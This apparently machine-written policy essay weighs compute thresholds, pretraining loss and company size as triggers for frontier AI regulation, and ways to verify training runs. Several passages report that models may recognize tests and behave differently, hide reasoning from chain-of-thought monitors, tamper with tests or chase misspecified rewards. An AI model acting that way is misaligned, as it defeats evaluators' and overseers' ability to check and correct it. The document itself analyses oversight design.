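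It is somewhat unclear how much of the recent progress came from post-training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates the speed-up to a few months when developers began to use more reinforcement learning (RL), train models to write out their reasoning, and use more compute on each answer. Because these changes came together, their effects are hard to separate. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL hasn't focused on that kind of setting.

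That result matters for the objection that a training threshold can't account for compute used when a model is run. A defender of thresholds can answer that the training count only determines which models are tested, and that testers should then give each model as much time and as many tools as a determined user would. This is a decent answer for models above the threshold, but not for those below it, because the threshold doesn't select them for testing.

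The price of extra reasoning also offers little protection. The 60-billion-parameter student model needs about 6×10^15 FLOP to write 50,000 tokens, which takes one H100 about two minutes even at 5% utilization. That cost is negligible for somebody who wants one dangerous answer, though it would add up for somebody running thousands of agents.

Distillation lets a follower reach a given level of capability with less compute of its own. Followers also copy proven methods, buy similar training tasks and sometimes steal secrets. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls all of this "drafting", as in cycling. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't draft so closely. A Chinese model below the compute threshold may therefore owe much of its capability to American training runs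 above it.

Thresholds may still have some value here. If followers depend on the leaders, rules that slow the leaders also slow the followers. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. A law could also cover distilled models directly, as New York's original RAISE Act did before the state dropped the provision in 2026.

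Compute thresholds for general-purpose models were not meant to identify small specialized models. A model trained only on biological sequences could be dangerous at a tiny fraction of 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler would leave such models partly to other regulation. The 2023 US executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for biological models. Setting separate thresholds helps if lawmakers know in advance which fields to worry about.

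### Other ways to decide who is covered

The simplest alternative is to keep a compute threshold but update it. Epoch AI has pointed out that the number of models above a fixed threshold grows quickly. But updates take time and attract lobbying. The EU's threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in late 2026, despite reported pressure from France and Germany to raise it.

A relative threshold, such as a tenth of the largest run so far, would rise automatically as runs grew. But it would also make a company's duties depend on the size of its competitors' runs, which they may keep secret. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6×10^25 FLOP when the largest known run is 5×10^26. The threshold is 5×10^25, so the model is covered. If a competitor then reveals a run of 10^27, the model is no longer covered, although it is just as dangerous as before. This is acceptable if the regulator wants to concentrate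 on a few leading companies, but it makes little sense if the worry is about a particular ability, such as helping to make a pathogen.

Lawmakers could instead adjust the count for better algorithms and regulate "effective compute". Heim and Koessler consider this a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become two to six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to between 2.5×10^25 and 2.8×10^24 after two years. Developers also improve their algorithms at different rates and are least willing to describe their best methods. A regulator would probably use an industry average, which would be least accurate for the company with the best algorithms.

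Capability tests measure what the law is concerned with more directly than compute does. But they need a finished or nearly finished model, so they can't replace a notice given before training. They can also understate what a model can do if the tester gives it too little time or poor tools, or if the model recognizes the test and behaves differently. OpenAI expects models to get better at recognizing tests. Requiring every developer to test every model would be expensive, so most proposals need a cheap filter to decide which models must be tested, and compute is the usual candidate. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests, or with the number of users so that the law also catches the most widely used models.

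Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) for attaching the main duties to the company. For example, a very large AI research budget could bring a developer under the law, whatever the size of its individual models. This approach fits how leading companies now work, since their risks include stolen algorithms and the internal use of unreleased models, which don't depend on the compute used to train a particular product. It also removes the incentive to keep a training run just below a compute threshold.

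A company's spending can be as poor a guide to danger as its training compute. A small company could build a dangerous model and stay exempt if it used an unusually efficient method or distilled a larger model. A spending trigger also requires defining AI research spending, deciding how to treat subsidiaries, and examining foreign companies' accounts.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a trigger that applies when a model has used more than 10^25 FLOP and its developer either earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The company test removes most of the objection about start-ups, so the compute test can be lower. But the duties are heavier than those in the state laws. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block or deter a dangerous deployment, with penalties tied to global revenue, so the threshold would determine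 more than who must file a report.

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is a useful test of that proposal. It has two models on Epoch AI's list above 10^25 FLOP, but it disclosed only $216 million of research computing for the year to June 2025. That figure excludes its own hardware and salaries, but even with them its total may well have been below the $1 billion threshold. The rules would then have covered it only if its AI revenue was high enough. Whether exempting it would be a flaw depends on the purpose of the rules. An exemption would spare a company with less money for compliance, but it would also leave out two models that exceeded the compute threshold.

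### Could pretraining loss replace compute?

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss instead of training compute. In the OpenAI post that published the company's losses, he argued that developers should agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and promise not to pass a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

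Pachocki sees pretraining as the source of a model's abilities and later training as a way to draw them out. On OpenAI's test data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. He reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, without knowing what they will be, and he thinks today's methods of checking a model's alignment will work less well by then. (If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%. At 0.76 it was 47%, and at 0.69 it would be 50%.)

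One advantage of a limit on loss over a limit on FLOP is that it wouldn't become looser as algorithms improved. If a developer found a way to train an equally good model with a third of the compute, the FLOP count would fall but the loss would stay the same. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by the blog thezvi, preferred loss to compute for this reason.

A limit could start to bind quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

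The recent slope isn't very certain, because OpenAI published figures for only 13 models in four years. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the bend in the curve might be an artifact of the measurement, but thezvi doubts this, while noting that the set of test data is small. Even if the bend is real, it doesn't measure algorithmic progress alone. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI systems doing the research.

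#### Comparing one company's loss with another's

Loss depends on the test data, which for OpenAI was its own private code. It also depends on the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer that makes longer tokens gives the model fewer but harder predictions, so the loss per token goes up even if the model predicts the text as a whole equally well.

Microsoft got around both problems. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, announced that the company had tested MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's data, with permission, and that the model uses the same tokenizer. Its loss was 0.819, which he put in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman acknowledged that this was a special case, and suggested that companies with different tokenizers report bits per byte:

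bits per byte = loss per token ÷ (0.693 × bytes per token)

Suppose one model has a loss of 0.80 nats per token on tokens that average four bytes, and another has a loss of 0.95 on tokens that average five. The first has the lower loss per token, but the second is the better predictor, because its loss is 0.274 bits per byte and the first model's is 0.289. Converting to bits per byte corrects for differences between tokenizers, but companies would still need a shared set of test text that none of them had trained on. Once enough people had access to that text, at least one company's model would probably have been trained on it.

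In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cautioned that only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves can be compared.

#### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered on 4 December. He called loss an excellent research tool that can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, and he shared OpenAI's aim of avoiding AI that improves itself without human oversight. He objected to loss as a limit mainly because RL can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家 reports the figures he gave for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's internal capability index.

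| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss but by 22 points in capability. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores 12 points below o3, so a loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3.

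Pachocki had already conceded that loss doesn't capture gains from chain-of-thought reasoning. His view could still hold despite Kaplan's table if a base model sets a ceiling on what later training can achieve, since a limit on loss would then also limit the final model's capabilities. But that ceiling seems very high. thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although they came out almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have permitted most of the progress between the two models.

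Kaplan also thinks loss would be easy to manipulate once it became a target. A developer might end pretraining at the limit, then train the model on the remaining text in a later stage that it calls something else. He also warned that limiting only pretraining would push developers to use more RL, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to aim for high scores or pursue the wrong goals.

There is some evidence that pushing developers toward less pretraining would make models behave worse. On Anthropic's automated test of misaligned behavior, where lower is better, its smaller model Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and the larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, with Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 in between. However, Kaplan noted that models have become more aware of being tested, which may account for some of the improvement.

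Kaplan would combine several measures instead of relying on a single limit on loss. Developers would run capability benchmarks after all training is finished, test directly whether a model can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies. Developers would also wait before using a new frontier model internally to build the next one.

These proposals cover what loss misses, but developers can train for benchmarks just as they can game a loss figure. The index in the table is Anthropic's own version, so companies would have to agree on a common one. Each company also recommended a number it already tracks, which may have influenced its choice.

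The two men disagree less about monitoring than the headlines suggested. Kaplan accepted that stronger base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. He also reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought when asked to. He still thinks developers can catch specific kinds of misconduct, such as tampering with a test, if they strengthen the monitoring models along with the models being monitored.

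Loss is known too late to replace compute as a legal trigger, because before pretraining is under way a developer can only predict it. It may work better as a second check on models the regulator already knows about. A sudden drop in loss would be a reason to look again at a model whose FLOP total seemed unremarkable.

### Can anyone check a developer's count?

A regulator can ask a developer for its parameter count, number of training tokens, chip-hours and utilization, and check whether the operation count agrees with the hardware estimate. A company hiding a large run would have to falsify all of these figures consistently and make them fit its electricity bills and cloud invoices.

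Cloud companies can provide a check that doesn't depend on the developer. Heim and Koessler note that a provider can confirm how much computing a customer used without learning trade secrets. Such records are especially useful for ruling out a large training run. At an H100's full 16-bit speed, 10^26 operations take about 28 million chip-hours, so a customer that rented fewer can't have done a 16-bit run of that size on those chips. (In 8-bit arithmetic the limit is 14 million.) Renting more doesn't prove that a customer did such a run, because it may have spent the hours on experiments or on serving users. A provider's records will also be incomplete if the developer splits its work among several providers or, like SpaceX, owns the chips.

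Outside auditors could see more, and Anthropic plans to let some work inside the company, but they may not be able to publish all the evidence they see. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep information from competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on evidence they can't examine, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic's.

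Satellite images and power records are available without anyone's cooperation, but they measure only what a site could do. The table gives the electricity that training runs of different sizes would need if they lasted 100 days and used 40% of the chips' peak 16-bit performance. The low figures assume NVIDIA's GB200 chips, and the high figures assume the less efficient Chinese chips at Huawei's Horinger site.

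| Training run | H100-equivalents | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 2–6 megawatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 23–61 megawatts |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 230–610 megawatts |

Epoch AI used Horinger's cooling equipment to estimate its power at 286 megawatts, so analysts can find and measure a site that could do a run of 10^27 FLOP. A site for 10^26 needs about a tenth of the power, and one for 10^25 could share a building with ordinary servers. In 100 days, Colossus 2 could perform either one run of 4×10^27 FLOP or forty runs of 10^26, and it would probably look much the same from above. The 2023 executive order partly addressed this by also requiring companies to report large clusters, whatever they used them for.

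Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sets out how inspectors could verify individual training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights during training. The developer would keep a record of the data and settings, and inspectors would repeat short stretches of training to check whether these produced the next snapshot. Inspectors would also track who owned the chips, so that a developer couldn't train on hardware they didn't know about.

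The scheme would let inspectors check a run without repeating all of it. It needs cooperation from chip makers and a reliable inventory of chips. The inventory may be harder to get. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 4% of those chips for 100 days.

### What if leading models need less than 10^26 FLOP?

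If Anthropic's figures are right, an American state that relies only on a threshold of 10^26 operations will miss most of the company's 2026 models. Lawmakers could fix much of this by lowering the threshold to 10^25 and exempting small companies, as Anthropic proposes. International agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters would be harder to fix.

In the post that drew attention to Anthropic's statement, backslashN cited Plan A, a proposal under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances. Plan A treats this as safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use those advances. That assumption fails if a cluster too small to be monitored can train a dangerous model, and backslashN wondered whether it had already failed. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause couldn't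 last as long.

Vladimir Nesov was less alarmed. He argued that the important number is the compute needed for the dangerous abilities. He guesses a threefold efficiency gain for 2026. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3×10^26 FLOP, a secret project with that gain would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2.

Even on Nesov's figures, though, the secret project wouldn't have to be very big. It would need 29,000 H100s to finish in 100 days, or about 11,000 to finish in 8.6 months. Another threefold gain in efficiency would bring the 100-day figure below 10,000. The project would also need chips for experiments, which at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai cost several times as much as the final runs. Published methods would make many of those experiments unnecessary, so the openness that Plan A requires would help the secret projects that the plan is meant to prevent.

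An agreement could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, which would require many more inspections, or by limiting how many chips anyone may hold outside monitored sites. With chip limits, inspectors wouldn't need to know what each run was for. But the limits would have to leave a cheater with fewer than about 10,000 H100s, and Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of two million H100s in three months.
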